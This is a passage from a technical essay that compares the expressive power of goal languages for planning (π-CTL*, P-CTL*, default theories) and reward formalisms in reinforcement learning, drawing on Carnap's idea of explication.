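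Renaming causes the opposite error. The 2006 paper writes Eπ and Aπ for the quantifiers over the policy's paths, while the dissertation uses the subscript "pol" instead of π. Taken literally, each version of π-CTL* has formulas that the other lacks, so neither is more expressive. A reader will match up the symbols, but Definition 9 doesn't allow for this. The problem is more serious when different people designed the languages. Dal Lago, Pistore and Traverso's language has its own operators for trying and failing, so Definition 9 cannot compare it with π-CTL* at all, even if the two languages express many of the same goals.

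### A formula as the witness

To show that P-CTL* adds expressive power to π-CTL*, one needs a goal that P-CTL* can express and π-CTL* cannot. Baral and Zhao use the intuitive goal G, under which the agent must guarantee p where possible and otherwise keep p reachable. Their argument therefore still relies on intuition. It also requires the P-CTL* formula for G to match the wording of G in every domain, which they do not prove.

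The formula itself can serve as the witness instead. Call it γ:

γ = Aπ□((EPAπ◇p → Aπ◇p) ∧ (¬EPAπ◇p → Aπ□Eπ◇p))

For an agent that always pushes at the shut door, the semantics of P-CTL* make γ true in the domain without the key and false in the domain with it. By the two-door proof, every π-CTL* formula has the same truth value for this policy in both domains, so no π-CTL* formula is equivalent to γ. Someone can accept this result even if they think γ is a poor rendering of G or don't mind an agent pushing at a door it could unlock.

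EPAπ◇p alone would be a shorter witness, since it is true at the shut door only if there is a key. But γ is a usable goal, whereas EPAπ◇p accepts either every policy or none.

A drawback of taking intuition out of the comparison is that a formal witness need not be a goal anyone wants. Suppose a language extends π-CTL* with a formula that is true whenever the domain has an odd number of actions. The agent has three actions with the key and two without it, so the same two doors prove that this language is strictly more expressive than π-CTL*. γ is more interesting because it resembles G, but people have to go back to the goal in words to judge that resemblance.

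### Matching formulas and policies

Both problems with symbols disappear if L₁ only needs some formula with the same effect as each formula of L₂. Zhao proposes this in the appendix to his dissertation. His Definition 55 requires a one-to-one mapping t from the formulas of L₂ to those of L₁ such that, for every f, Φ and s,

Pset₂(f, Φ, s) = Pset₁(t(f), Φ, s) ∩ P₂(Φ)

If L₂ is a renamed copy of L₁, t just replaces the symbols. If L₂ has □ and L₁ does not, t can rewrite □f as ¬◇¬f. This rewriting is not one-to-one, because L₂ also contains ¬◇¬p, so t sends both □p and ¬◇¬p to ¬◇¬p. Padding can fix this, since f, f ∧ f and f ∧ f ∧ f are different formulas with the same meaning. But the one-to-one requirement does nothing useful here, and the definition would be better without it.

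The main text of the dissertation splits Definition 9 into two stricter relations. L₁ is "syntax-advanced" over L₂ if both have the same policies, L₁ has additional formulas, and each formula of L₂ is satisfied by the same policies in both languages. L₁ is "policy-advanced" over L₂ if both have the same formulas, L₁ has additional policies, and each policy of L₂ satisfies the same formulas in both languages. A language can no longer be above itself, but whether one language is syntax-advanced over another still depends on which symbols they have, as the table shows.

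| Relation | A language compared with itself | π-CTL* with □ and without □ | A language and a renamed copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition 9 | holds | holds only for the language with □ | fails in both directions |
| Syntax-advanced | fails | holds only for the language with □ | fails in both directions |
| Mapping of formulas | holds | holds in both directions | holds in both directions |

When the policies are equal, the direct proof of Proposition 2 also works for a mapping t of formulas. If f expresses g in L₂, then t(f) expresses g in L₁.

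Zhao's Definition 56 maps policies instead. It maps each policy of L₂ to a policy of L₁ that satisfies the same formulas of L₂. This is useful when the policies of two languages are different kinds of object, but the definition is too permissive. Suppose two languages have the same policies and a single formula f, and differ only at the shut door, where f accepts the policies that push in the first language and the policies that wait in the second. If we map each policy that pushes there to the otherwise identical policy that waits there, and vice versa, the definition makes each language at least as expressive as the other, even though only the first can express the goal of pushing.

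The example contradicts Zhao's claim in Proposition 30 that, under Definition 56 with equal policies, L₁ can express whatever L₂ can. In his proof, he tacitly assumes that every policy is its own partner. A sensible repair would be to require partners to have the same paths, as they do when he maps memoryless policies to history-dependent ones.

A mapping of formulas also has to work for all domains at once. If the translator could look at the domain first, P-CTL* would often have no advantage over π-CTL*. Whether EPf is true at a state does not depend on the policy the agent is following. In a finite domain whose states all differ in their propositions, the translator could therefore replace EPf with a description of the states where it is true, starting with the innermost quantifier. In the domain without the key, EPAπ◇p is true only when the door is open, so the translator could replace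 it with p, and γ would reduce to

Aπ□(¬p → Aπ□Eπ◇p)

With the key, EPAπ◇p is true in both states, so γ reduces to Aπ□Aπ◇p. Both results are formulas of π-CTL*. P-CTL* is more expressive because γ works in both domains, and a user can write it before finding out about the key.

### Limits on translation in other fields

Researchers on programming languages face a similar problem. Most programming languages can compute the same functions, so comparing what they can compute doesn't distinguish them. Felleisen (1991), in *On the expressive power of programming languages*, developed a formal notion of expressiveness to test the informal claims people make about such languages.

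Part of his framework is close to Definition 9. Felleisen calls a language L a conservative extension of L₀ if it adds constructs to L₀ and every L₀ program terminates in L exactly when it terminates in L₀. He counts the new constructs as expressible in L₀ if some computable translation leaves the constructs of L₀ in place and turns every program of L into a program of L₀ that terminates exactly when the original does. Under a stricter notion, macro-expressibility, each new construct must also translate to a fixed template. For example, a language with "while" can express "repeat s until e" as "s; while not e do s".

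Several operators of the goal languages have templates of this kind. The template for □f is ¬◇¬f, and the template for APf is ¬EP¬f, so AP adds no expressiveness to a language that already has EP. EP has no template in π-CTL*, because π-CTL* has no formula equivalent to EPAπ◇p.

Felleisen also has a test that resembles the two doors. If two pieces of code are interchangeable in every program of L₀, but swapping them changes whether some program of L terminates, then the new constructs in L are not macro-expressible in L₀. He proves that the converse fails, so L₀ may be unable to macro-express a construct even when no such pair exists. Baral and Zhao's test has the same limitation, although it uses pairs of domains instead of pairs of code.

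Felleisen can separate languages that compute the same functions because he requires the translation to leave old constructs in place. Some procedures evaluate their argument before they start, and others evaluate it only when they use it. If evaluating the argument never ends, a procedure of the second kind that ignores its argument still terminates, but one of the first kind does not. He proves that a simple language with only one kind of procedure cannot express the other. Comparing goal languages by satisfying sets does not require the translation to preserve constructs, so t(f) may be organised quite differently from f.

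It also does not limit the length of t(f). Length is central in Nebel (2000), *On the Compilability and Expressive Power of Propositional Planning Formalisms*, which compares formalisms for describing planning problems and counts one as at least as expressive as another if it can describe the same problems and plans concisely. Deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete in all the formalisms he considers, so the usual measure of computational difficulty does not separate them.

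Nebel's translations, which he calls compilation schemes, may take any amount of time to compute, but their output can be at most polynomially longer than the input. The translated problem must have a plan exactly when the original does. The translator must also translate the actions without using the initial state or the goal. Otherwise it could determine whether the problem has a plan and output a tiny problem with the same answer, and all planning formalisms would count as equally expressive. This restriction has much the same purpose as fixing the mapping t before anyone knows the domain.

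A compilation scheme preserves plan size exactly if it adds at most a constant number of steps. It preserves plan size linearly if the new plan's length is at most a constant multiple of the old plan's length plus a constant, and polynomially if the new length is at most a polynomial in the sizes of the old plan and the problem. In STRIPS, a simple formalism, an action's preconditions can require propositions to be true but not false. To allow "p is false" as a precondition, the translator adds a new proposition that stands for it and adjusts every action that changes p. Plans keep the same number of steps, so negative preconditions add no expressive power in Nebel's sense.

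Conditional effects, which happen only if some condition holds when the agent acts, are harder to remove. Nebel proves that no compilation scheme can eliminate them if plans may grow only linearly, but that one can if they may grow polynomially. Whether conditional effects add expressive power therefore depends on how much longer a plan may become.

The two approaches can disagree. Suppose we add the operator "f if and only if g" to a goal language, using the template (f ∧ g) ∨ (¬f ∧ ¬g). The operator is macro-expressible, but the template copies f and g twice each, so expanding n nested uses can multiply the length by about 2ⁿ. A cleverer translation might avoid this growth, but Felleisen's definition does not require one.

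### Embedding several languages in one

Another way to compare goal languages is to translate them all into a common one. Son, Pontelli and Baral (2012), in *A Non-Monotonic Goal Specification Language for Planning with Preferences*, attempt this with default logic, a logic for rules that have exceptions. They start from a basic language, which is LTL with a few additions, such as an operator for what must be true at the end of a plan. A policy satisfies a formula of this language if every run of the policy does.

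They assume that every other goal language is a "conservative extension" of the basic one, in a weaker sense than Definition 9. The larger language must contain the basic formulas, and any plan that satisfies a basic formula in the basic language must still satisfy it in the larger one. But a plan that fails a formula in the basic language may satisfy it in the larger one. So a language that required a formula to be true of only one run of a policy would count as a conservative extension, even though the basic language requires it to be true of every run.

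Son and colleagues then combine formulas into default theories. A default has a precondition, a justification and a consequence. If the formulas accepted so far imply the precondition and do not contradict the justification, the consequence becomes part of the goal. A theory can still be useful when it contains two goals that no plan can satisfy together, because the defaults can be written so that each solution satisfies one of them. Ordering the defaults can give one goal priority.

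Some earlier languages fit into this framework better than others. Son and colleagues represent a planner that adds up rewards and penalties for n preferences by giving each subset of the preferences its own default. This embedding is far from concise, since it needs 2ⁿ defaults, or more than a million for twenty preferences. They cannot easily represent a language with several levels of preference. They also say that the basic language can express the CTL* part of π-CTL*, but it cannot express all CTL* formulas. A basic formula depends only on the policy's runs, and the charging-station goal depends on detours outside those runs.

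Son and colleagues report that their language cannot currently express the policy quantifiers of P-CTL*. They suggest adding the quantifiers to the basic language and believe that default theories would then capture P-CTL*. This is plausible but would show little about expressive power, because the framework accepts any goal language as its base. A theory with no defaults and a single formula f has the same solutions as f, so every language embeds in the framework once it is added to the base.

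However, the defaults do contribute something of their own. Suppose the base language is π-CTL* and there are two defaults without preconditions. One has Aπ◇p as both its justification and its consequence, and the other has Aπ□Eπ◇p as both. A set of formulas contradicts a justification if no plan in the domain satisfies the formulas and the justification together. At the shut door with the key, some policy satisfies both Aπ◇p and Aπ□Eπ◇p, so both become part of the goal and the agent must use the key. Without the key, no policy satisfies Aπ◇p, so only Aπ□Eπ◇p becomes part of the goal and the agent must push.

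These two defaults give the right answer for both doors, which no single formula of π-CTL* can do. They work because checking a justification involves all the policies in the domain, much as evaluating EP does. But a default applies to the plan as a whole and cannot appear inside a formula, so this theory covers only what is possible from the initial state. The goal G requires the agent to guarantee p whenever a guarantee becomes possible, including after a lucky step, and γ expresses this by placing EP inside Aπ□.

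## Defining a goal as a function of the agent's situation

Because the conservative comparison is only between formal languages, it cannot show whether a language has a formula for an intuitive goal, one that someone has so far stated only in words. In his dissertation, Zhao returns to that question and defines a goal as a mathematical function instead of a sentence in ordinary language, so that a proof can settle whether a formula matches it.

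### From final states to functions

Zhao starts with the narrowest definition of a goal and widens it in steps. In classical planning, a goal is a set of final states, and the agent succeeds by ending in one of them. Maintenance goals and restrictions on the route do not fit this definition, so Zhao next considers defining a goal as a set of paths. A policy meets such a goal if all its paths belong to the set.

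A set of paths is enough when each policy produces only one path. The stuck door shows why it is not enough when actions have uncertain effects. Starting from the shut state, waiting, using the key and always pushing have the following path sets:

- Wait contains a single path, on which the door stays shut for ever.
- Key contains a single path, on which the door is open from the first step onwards.
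- Push contains, for every n ≥ 1, the path on which the door first opens on the nth push. It also contains the path on which the door never opens.

The only path in Wait also belongs to Push, so any set of paths that includes all of Push also includes all of Wait. A user who accepts pushing then has to accept waiting too. To avoid this, a goal can be a set of path sets, each describing one acceptable way for things to turn out. Under the goal {Push, Key}, pushing and using the key are acceptable, but waiting is not, because Wait is only a subset of Push and not a member of the goal.

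A fixed set of path sets still cannot express G, the goal of guaranteeing an open door where possible and otherwise keeping one reachable. An agent that always pushes has the path set Push whether or not it has a key. The fixed set either contains Push or doesn't, so it accepts pushing in both domains or in neither. Zhao calls such goals "absolute" because they do not depend on the agent's options. A user who wants the best available option needs a goal that changes with the options available.

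Zhao's final definition treats a goal as a function g that takes an initial state s and a domain Φ and returns a set of path sets, g(s, Φ). A policy meets the goal if its path set from s is a member of g(s, Φ). He also considers adding the agent's class of policies as a third argument. Including Φ adds more to the definition than including s, because every path already contains its initial state. Within one domain, we could therefore pool the acceptable path sets for all initial states and still tell which belong to which.

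### When a formula expresses a goal

Each formula determines a function too. For a formula φ of π-CTL* or P-CTL*, Zhao writes φ(s, Φ) for the set that contains the path set of every policy that satisfies φ in Φ from s. The formula expresses the goal g if

φ(s, Φ) = g(s, Φ) for every state s and every domain Φ.

For LTL and CTL*, he uses the simpler kind of goal, where φ(s, Φ) is a set of paths and all of a policy's paths must be in that set. In LTL, whether a path belongs to the set depends only on the path itself. In CTL*, it can also depend on other paths in the domain, and in P-CTL*, the value of a formula can depend on which policies the domain allows.

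The definition fixes a defect in the two-domain test. A goal is now inexpressible exactly when every formula differs from g in some situation, which may be different for each formula. The goal that p holds at every even step, which the two-domain test could not detect, therefore counts as inexpressible in the fragment of π-CTL* that has no formula for it. Nobody has to judge an endless series of domains to show this, because g already gives the answer for each one. One can also now prove or refute a claim that some formula expresses a goal.

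A drawback of path sets is that they omit what a policy would do in states the agent never reaches. Suppose a robot in a hall can go to an office, where p is true and which it cannot leave, or to a side room, from which it can also reach the office. Two policies both send the robot straight from the hall to the office. If it were in the side room, one policy would send it to the office and the other would make it stay where it is. Both policies have the same single path from the hall.

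The π-CTL* formula A□Eπ◇p distinguishes the two policies. It requires a policy to keep p reachable from every state the domain could lead to, including states the agent never plans to visit, which makes sense if somebody might push the robot off course. Zhao lists it among the goals a planner might have to handle. The formula accepts only the policy that would leave the side room, but φ(hall, Φ) contains the path set that both policies share, so the function counts both as meeting the goal.

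The easiest repair is to let g(s, Φ) be a set of policies instead of a set of path sets. This changes nothing for the two doors, because policies with the same paths from the shut state satisfy the same formulas there.

### The two doors without "intuitively"

Proposition 4 of the dissertation restates the two-door result for functions. Φ₁ is the domain with the key and Φ₂ the domain without it. With one correction, explained below, Zhao's goal has these values:

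g(shut, Φ₁) = {Key}

g(shut, Φ₂) = {Push}

Suppose some π-CTL* formula φ expresses g. Then Push belongs to φ(shut, Φ₂), so some policy with that path set satisfies φ in Φ₂. Any such policy pushes at the shut door, and an open door stays open whatever the policy does, so we can take the policy to be "always push". By the earlier induction, "always push" satisfies the same π-CTL* formulas in both domains, so it also satisfies φ in Φ₁. Push therefore belongs to φ(shut, Φ₁), which must equal {Key} if φ expresses g. Push and Key are different sets, so φ cannot express g.

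The two-domain test required a policy that "intuitively" satisfies the goal in one domain but not in the other. Here the corresponding premise is that Push is in g(shut, Φ₂) but not in g(shut, Φ₁), which anyone can check by looking at the two values.

The second value, the path set for pushing, needs a correction. Zhao writes it as s₁s₁*s₂s₂*, where s₁ is the shut state and s₂ the open one. This set contains only paths that stay at s₁ for some time and then move to s₂ for good. By his own definition of a policy's paths, it should also include the path that stays at s₁ forever, because the push may fail every time.

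The omission matters because every policy in Φ₂ has the never-opening path, so no policy has exactly the path set that he printed. Since φ(s, Φ) contains only path sets of actual policies, no formula of any of his languages could express the printed goal. Proposition 4 would still be true, but for an irrelevant reason, and his claim that P-CTL* can express the goal would be false. With the missing path restored, the P-CTL* formula γ from the previous section has exactly the two values above.

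The fairness condition would rule out the missing path, but it doesn't justify the printed goal. Under that condition, always pushing would meet G even with the key, yet the function would still reject it in that case.

### Most functions have no formula

According to Proposition 4, there is a goal that π-CTL* cannot express. When goals are functions, a claim of this form is easy to prove for every goal language with finite formulas and countably many symbols. The proof applies Cantor's diagonal argument to a row of corridors.

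Let corridor n have n + 1 rooms in a line. The agent starts in the first room and can walk on or stay where it is, and both actions are deterministic. "Always walk" and "always stay" then have one path each, and the two paths differ. A language of this kind has only countably many formulas, so we can put them in a list φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on. Now define a goal g as follows:

- If φₙ accepts the path set of "always walk" in corridor n, g accepts only the path set of "always stay" there.
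- If φₙ does not accept it, g accepts only the path set of "always walk" there.
- In every other situation, g accepts nothing.

For every n, g differs from φₙ on whether the agent should walk in corridor n, so no formula in the list expresses g. There are also far more such goals than formulas. Each set of positive integers gives a different goal, under which the agent should walk in the corridors whose numbers are in the set and stay put in the others. There are uncountably many such sets, and the formulas can express only countably many of these goals.

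P-CTL* also cannot express every goal. Adding more operators would not help, because the extended language would still have only countably many formulas and the same argument would apply. Some of the missing goals, such as g, are computable. A corridor has finitely many memoryless policies, so a program can go through the P-CTL* formulas in order, check each in its own corridor, and calculate what g requires there.

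Nobody would want a robot to follow g, because whether it should walk or stay in corridor 17 depends on which formula is seventeenth in the list. But we can ignore g for this reason only if we already have some idea of which goals are worth expressing. The mathematical definition doesn't provide one, because it makes the corridor goal and the two-door goal the same kind of object. A proof that a language cannot express some function is therefore of little interest until someone argues that a user could want that function.

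For the two doors, Zhao supplies that argument with an English sentence stating the same requirement as G. His proof specifies only two of g's values, and infinitely many functions share them. Some follow the English sentence everywhere, some apply it only at the start, and others become arbitrary once the agent leaves the two doors. None of them has a π-CTL* formula, but readers care about g because it resembles the English sentence. Intuition is still needed to choose the function, although the proof no longer uses it.

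### What kind of claim is "this is what the sentence meant"?

The claim that g is what the user's sentence meant can't be a theorem, because only g is a mathematical object. It isn't a mere stipulation either, since the user can reply that g gets the sentence wrong. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap described such claims in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), where he used the term "explication" for replacing an inexact concept with a more exact one for some theoretical purpose.

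One of Carnap's examples is "fish". The everyday concept works well for fishmongers, but biologists replaced it with a narrower one, roughly "cold-blooded aquatic vertebrate", which excludes whales. Brun (2015), in *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering*, distinguishes two phases in Carnap's procedure. People first clarify the old concept informally, by choosing one meaning if the word has several and describing cases where the concept clearly applies or clearly does not. They then introduce the new concept with explicit rules. The judgments about the two doors, that pushing without a key clearly meets G and pushing with one clearly fails it, belong to the first phase, and defining g belongs to the second.

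Carnap holds that replacements for an inexact concept can be more or less adequate, but that none is uniquely correct. He gives four criteria, each a matter of degree. The new concept should be similar enough to the old one to replace it where it matters, more exact, fruitful (meaning it supports many general laws), and as simple as the other three criteria allow.

Defining a goal as a function with a value for every situation is highly exact. The definition is also fruitful, at least for the theory of goal languages, because it turns questions about expressing a goal into questions that can be answered by proof. Its similarity to the intuitive idea of a goal is harder to assess. The two values match most people's judgments about the doors, but a user could still reject what the function requires in another situation.

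A table of a function's values for every state and domain would be endless, so in practice a researcher will choose a function with a short description. If that description is a P-CTL* formula such as γ, then P-CTL* expresses the goal trivially, because the formula was used to define the goal. The result about π-CTL* does not have this problem, since it depends only on what g does at the two doors. But showing that P-CTL* captures G would require a reason, independent of P-CTL*, to think that γ matches G.

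That reason would have to be given in ordinary language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, a supplement to its entry on Carnap, attributes to Howard Stein the point that people deciding which of two explications is better have to step outside the language of both and discuss what the concept is for. Whatever theorems are proved about π-CTL* or P-CTL*, the user still has to look at cases and say, in conversation, which behaviour is acceptable.

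Peter Strawson objected in 1963 that explication only serves "to change the subject" and leaves the philosophical problem unsolved. Carnap answered that many such problems arise from the vagueness of ordinary language, and that a problem which disappears in a more exact language was never a real one. This answer is less convincing for goals, because someone who asks a robot to do its best with a door has a real request, which remains after a designer replaces it with a function. Biologists could stop classifying whales as fish because the new concept served biology better. If a designer reclassifies a case in the same way, the robot may do something the user had clearly ruled out, so similarity to the original concept deserves more weight here than in zoology.

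Still, Zhao has a good reply. People can inspect, dispute and reuse a written function much more than an intuitive goal. When two people disagree about a sentence such as G, they may not know whether they have different goals or have made different mistakes about the same one. If each has written down a function, they can look for a state and a domain where the values differ and discuss that case. Even if neither likes a function, both can accept every theorem about it and test a new language against it years later.

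Carnap's own work on confirmation shows how much this can help. Carl Hempel had shown in 1945 that several plausible assumptions about when evidence "confirms" a hypothesis together imply that every statement confirms every other. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Carnap distinguished two exact concepts of confirmation: making a hypothesis more probable than some threshold, and making it more probable than it was before. If the threshold is 50%, evidence that raises a hypothesis's probability from 1% to 10% confirms it only in the second sense. The paradox came from combining assumptions that were plausible for one concept with assumptions that were plausible for the other.

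The slip in Proposition 4 is a smaller example of the same advantage. Anyone who compares the printed path set with Zhao's definition of a policy's paths can find the missing path, show that no policy meets the printed goal in the domain without the key, and correct the slip without asking Zhao what he meant.

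## Comparing formalisms by how they sort or rank policies

Zhao's functions must have a value for every domain. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where agents learn from numerical rewards, usually start with a single domain and directly specify the policies they want. A task is then a set of acceptable policies, or a ranking of all policies from best to worst. A formalism can express the task if one of its specifications produces that set or ranking, and this can be proved or disproved.

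### Rewards and returns

An environment is a domain together with the probability of starting in each state and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. Policies can also be random, for example choosing one action with probability 0.7 and another with 0.3. A trajectory s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, … records the agent's actions as well as the states, so it contains more than a path.

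The designer specifies a task with a reward function R, which assigns a number R(s, a, s′) to each transition from s to s′ by action a. Researchers call this a Markov reward because it depends only on the current transition and not on anything earlier. A discount factor δ, at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less. The return of a trajectory is

R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + δR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + δ²R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

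A reward of 1 at every step, for example, gives a return of 1/(1 − δ), which is 10 when δ = 0.9. A policy can lead to many trajectories, so its score J(π) is its expected return, the average of the trajectories' returns weighted by their probabilities. The agent tries to find a policy with the highest score.

Richard Sutton's 2004 reward hypothesis is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total of a single numerical reward. If that is right, designers need no other goal language.

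### Three kinds of task

To test the hypothesis, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind, and a learning agent, Bob, who maximises whatever reward she gives him. Alice's task and her way of conveying it are separate things, and a reward function is only a way of conveying it. She can define the task itself in any of three ways:

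- as a set of acceptable policies
- as a partial ordering of policies, which may leave some pairs unranked
- as a partial ordering of trajectories of a fixed length, which lets her care how the agent reaches a goal and how long it takes.

A set of acceptable policies is like a formula's satisfying set, except that Alice doesn't need a formula to pick it out. A reward function realises the set if all the acceptable policies have the same score and every other policy has a lower one. Abel and colleagues also consider a looser standard, which lets the acceptable policies have different scores as long as each scores higher than every unacceptable policy.

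They prove that, for each of the three kinds, there is an environment and a task that no Markov reward can express. In one example, two policies differ only in what they do in a state the agent never reaches. Both produce the same trajectories, so no reward can rank one above the other. π-CTL* can sometimes separate such policies, as the formula A□Eπ◇p did in the side-room example.

### The same action in both states

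Other tasks have no Markov reward even though the policies behave differently in states the agent does visit. For example, suppose an environment has two states, left and right, and two actions, a and b. Either action moves the agent to the other state, and the agent starts on the left. The policy ab takes a on the left and b on the right, and aa, ba and bb are defined similarly. Alice wants the agent to take the same action in both states and doesn't mind which, so the acceptable policies are aa and bb.

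The agent is on the left at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on, and on the right at the other steps. If it takes action x on the left and y on the right, its score is

J(xy) = (R(left, x) + δR(right, y)) / (1 − δ²)

The score is a sum of two parts, one that depends only on x and one that depends only on y. It follows that

J(aa) + J(bb) = J(ab) + J(ba)

because both sides contain the same four parts. If aa and bb each scored higher than both ab and ba, the left side would be larger than the right. So no Markov reward expresses the task, even by the looser standard.

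Abel and colleagues use the mirror image of this task, in which the agent must take different actions in the two states. They also mention a robot on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, explain these cases with a general condition. A set of policies is the set of optimal policies for some Markov reward exactly when there is a list of permitted actions for each state and the set consists of all the policies that keep to the lists and no others. A list that allows both aa and bb has to permit both actions in both states, so it allows ab and ba as well. For the same reason, no Markov reward makes it uniquely optimal to play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, since always playing rock would be just as good. (The condition concerns policies that are optimal from every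 state, since a policy's choices in states it never reaches do not affect its score.)

Alice can find out whether her task has a reward function without looking for a proof of this kind. Abel and colleagues give an algorithm that compares the acceptable policies with their "fringe", the policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single action. Scores are linear in the rewards, so a linear program can search for rewards that give all acceptable policies the same score and every fringe policy a score lower by at least some margin ε. The program maximizes ε, and the task has a reward function if and only if the maximum is positive. Here the fringe of aa and bb consists of ab and ba. Adding the requirements J(ab) + ε ≤ J(aa) and J(ba) + ε ≤ J(bb) and using the equation above gives 2ε ≤ 0, so the algorithm reports that no reward function exists.

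Abel and colleagues also ran this algorithm on random sets of acceptable policies, 200 for each setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, no reward function could express some of the sets, and the proportion of such sets rose as the acceptable policies became less alike. But few people would want a randomly chosen set of policies, so these proportions don't indicate how often designers will have this problem.

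### The same task in temporal logic

LTL can express the task if its propositions describe transitions as well as states. If a is true at a step when the agent takes action a, and b likewise, the formula is

□a ∨ □b

It is true of the trajectories of aa and bb, and false of those of ab and ba.

*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) uses LTL in this way, giving the formula (a → ◯b) ∧ (b → ◯a) for the mirror-image task. Because the formula has no □ in front, it tests only the first two steps. That is enough for the four deterministic policies, because the agent visits both states in two steps. The □ matters for random policies. An agent that tosses a coin at every step satisfies the formula with probability one half, but with probability zero if □ is added.

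Neither π-CTL* nor P-CTL* can express the task, because their propositions describe only states. All four policies have the same path from the left state (left, right, left, right, …), and they also share their path from the right state. The truth of a π-CTL* formula depends on the agent's policy only through the paths it produces from each state, so every formula accepts all four policies or none of them. The policy quantifiers of P-CTL* don't help, since whether some policy achieves f doesn't depend on the policy the agent is following. Adding Baral and Zhao's nop action, which this environment lacks, wouldn't change this, because the four policies would still share their paths. Zhao's goals have the same limitation if their values are sets of path sets, but not if the values are sets of policies.

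One remedy is to include the agent's last action in the state. Let a′ mean that the last action was a, and b′ that it was b. The π-CTL* formula Aπ◯(□a′ ∨ □b′) then expresses the task. So does a Markov reward that gives 1 whenever the agent repeats its last action. The policies aa and bb score δ/(1 − δ), while ab and ba score 0. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) similarly note in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that a simple way of constructing states can resolve a counterexample from Abel and colleagues.

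The same remedy works for both π-CTL* and Markov rewards, but they fail on the original task for different reasons. π-CTL* can't refer to actions. A Markov reward can depend on the action, but the return only sums the rewards from separate steps, so it can't depend on whether the actions at two steps match.

### Seventeen formalisms

Subramani and colleagues compare 17 formalisms by the rankings they can produce. Write Ord_X(E) for the set of policy orderings that the specifications of a formalism X produce in an environment E. Each ordering ranks every memoryless policy, including random ones, and may contain ties. X can express Y if

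Ord_Y(E) ⊆ Ord_X(E) for every environment E,

where E has finitely many states and actions. The specification of X that does the work may be different in each environment.

This definition avoids two problems of Baral and Zhao's conservative comparison, because changing a formalism's symbols or adding a second way to write the same thing doesn't change its orderings. The definition also covers goal languages, since a formula ranks the policies that satisfy it above those that don't.

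Subramani and colleagues, however, score a policy by the probability that the LTL formula is true, whereas Zhao requires the formula to be true on every path. Suppose each push at the stuck door works with probability one half. An agent that always pushes opens the door with probability 1, so pushing and using the key get the same score for ◇p. Under Zhao's requirement, pushing fails ◇p. π-CTL* can still express a probability-1 condition, because in a finite environment a memoryless policy makes □◇p true with probability 1 exactly when it satisfies the strong cyclic formula Aπ□Eπ◇p.

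Five of the 17 formalisms are especially useful to compare, because none of them can express any of the others:

| Formalism | How it scores a policy | An ordering it cannot express | Some of the others that can |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit average reward | average reward per step in the long run | one route above another, when both end in the same loop | LTL, reward machines |
| LTL | probability that a formula is true | three deterministic policies in strict order, when nothing is random | limit average reward, reward machines |
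| Reward machine | expected return, with a finite machine that changes the reward function as events occur | never leaving a room above all other policies, with the others tied | limit average reward, LTL |
| Regularised reinforcement learning | expected return, minus a penalty that depends on how the policy randomises | the same action in both states above different actions | LTL, reward machines |
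| Outer nonlinear Markov reward | any function f of the expected return | policies that use all three actions above policies that omit one | LTL, reward machines |

Some of these failures have short explanations. An LTL formula is either true or false of a trajectory, so it can divide deterministic policies in a deterministic environment into only two classes. Outer nonlinear rewards fail because, if three actions have different rewards, some mixture of all three has the same expected return as always taking the one with the middle reward, so f gives both policies the same score. If two of the rewards are equal, the agent can shift probability between those actions without changing its score.

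Subramani and colleagues conclude that each of the five formalisms can express an ordering that none of the other four can. Their proofs compare two formalisms at a time, which leaves open whether any single ordering is inexpressible in all four others. One of their examples provides such an ordering for regularised reinforcement learning. The agent chooses once among three actions, and the specification prefers policies that don't randomise. Limit average reward, LTL and reward machines would score a random choice as an average of the three actions' scores, so they can't rank it below all three. Outer nonlinear rewards can't express the ordering either, because randomising between the actions with the highest and lowest rewards can give the same expected reward as the middle action, and therefore the same score.

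For limit average reward, LTL and reward machines, we can combine the environments where the four rivals fail into one with a random start. To match the ordering in the combined environment, a rival would also have to match it in the part where it is known to fail. Outer nonlinear rewards need a different example. In the two-state environment with a random start, we choose rewards so that the expected return measures the difference between the probabilities of taking a on the left and on the right. We then set f to 1 if the difference is at least one half in either direction, and to 0 otherwise. Regularised reinforcement learning can't reproduce this ordering even for the four deterministic policies, and the scores of the other three rivals vary too smoothly to jump at one half.

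The comparison covers 289 ordered pairs of formalisms, including each formalism paired with itself. Subramani and colleagues present the results in a Hasse diagram, in which arrows lead from each formalism to those it can express. Reward machines, regularised reinforcement learning and outer nonlinear rewards can all express everything that Markov rewards can. Arbitrary functions from trajectories to numbers are higher in the diagram, and functions of the whole probability distribution over trajectories are above those. In the formalism at the top, one simply writes down the ordering of policies.

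Some formalisms are equally expressive only because the definitions allow impractical functions. For example, applying an arbitrary function to the return of each trajectory is as expressive as scoring the trajectories directly. Suppose there are nine possible transitions, each with a different whole-number reward from 0 to 8, and the discount factor δ is 1/10. The return is then a decimal number whose digits list every transition in order, so a function of the return can depend on anything that happened. Subramani and colleagues acknowledge that this would require infinite precision, and suggest repeating the comparison with restrictions on the functions.

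### One separation in full

The room example in the table shows how these proofs work. An agent starts in a room and can stay or leave at each step. Once it has left, it can't come back. For each probability q, let π_q be the policy that leaves with probability q at every step. The task ranks π₀, which never leaves, above every other policy and ranks the others equally.

LTL expresses this with the formula □room. The formula is certain to hold under π₀. For any q > 0, the probability that the agent is still in the room after n steps is (1 − q)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the formula has probability 0. Limit average reward also works, with a reward of 1 for each step in the room. The average is 1 for π₀ and 0 for the others, because a finite time in the room does not affect the limit.

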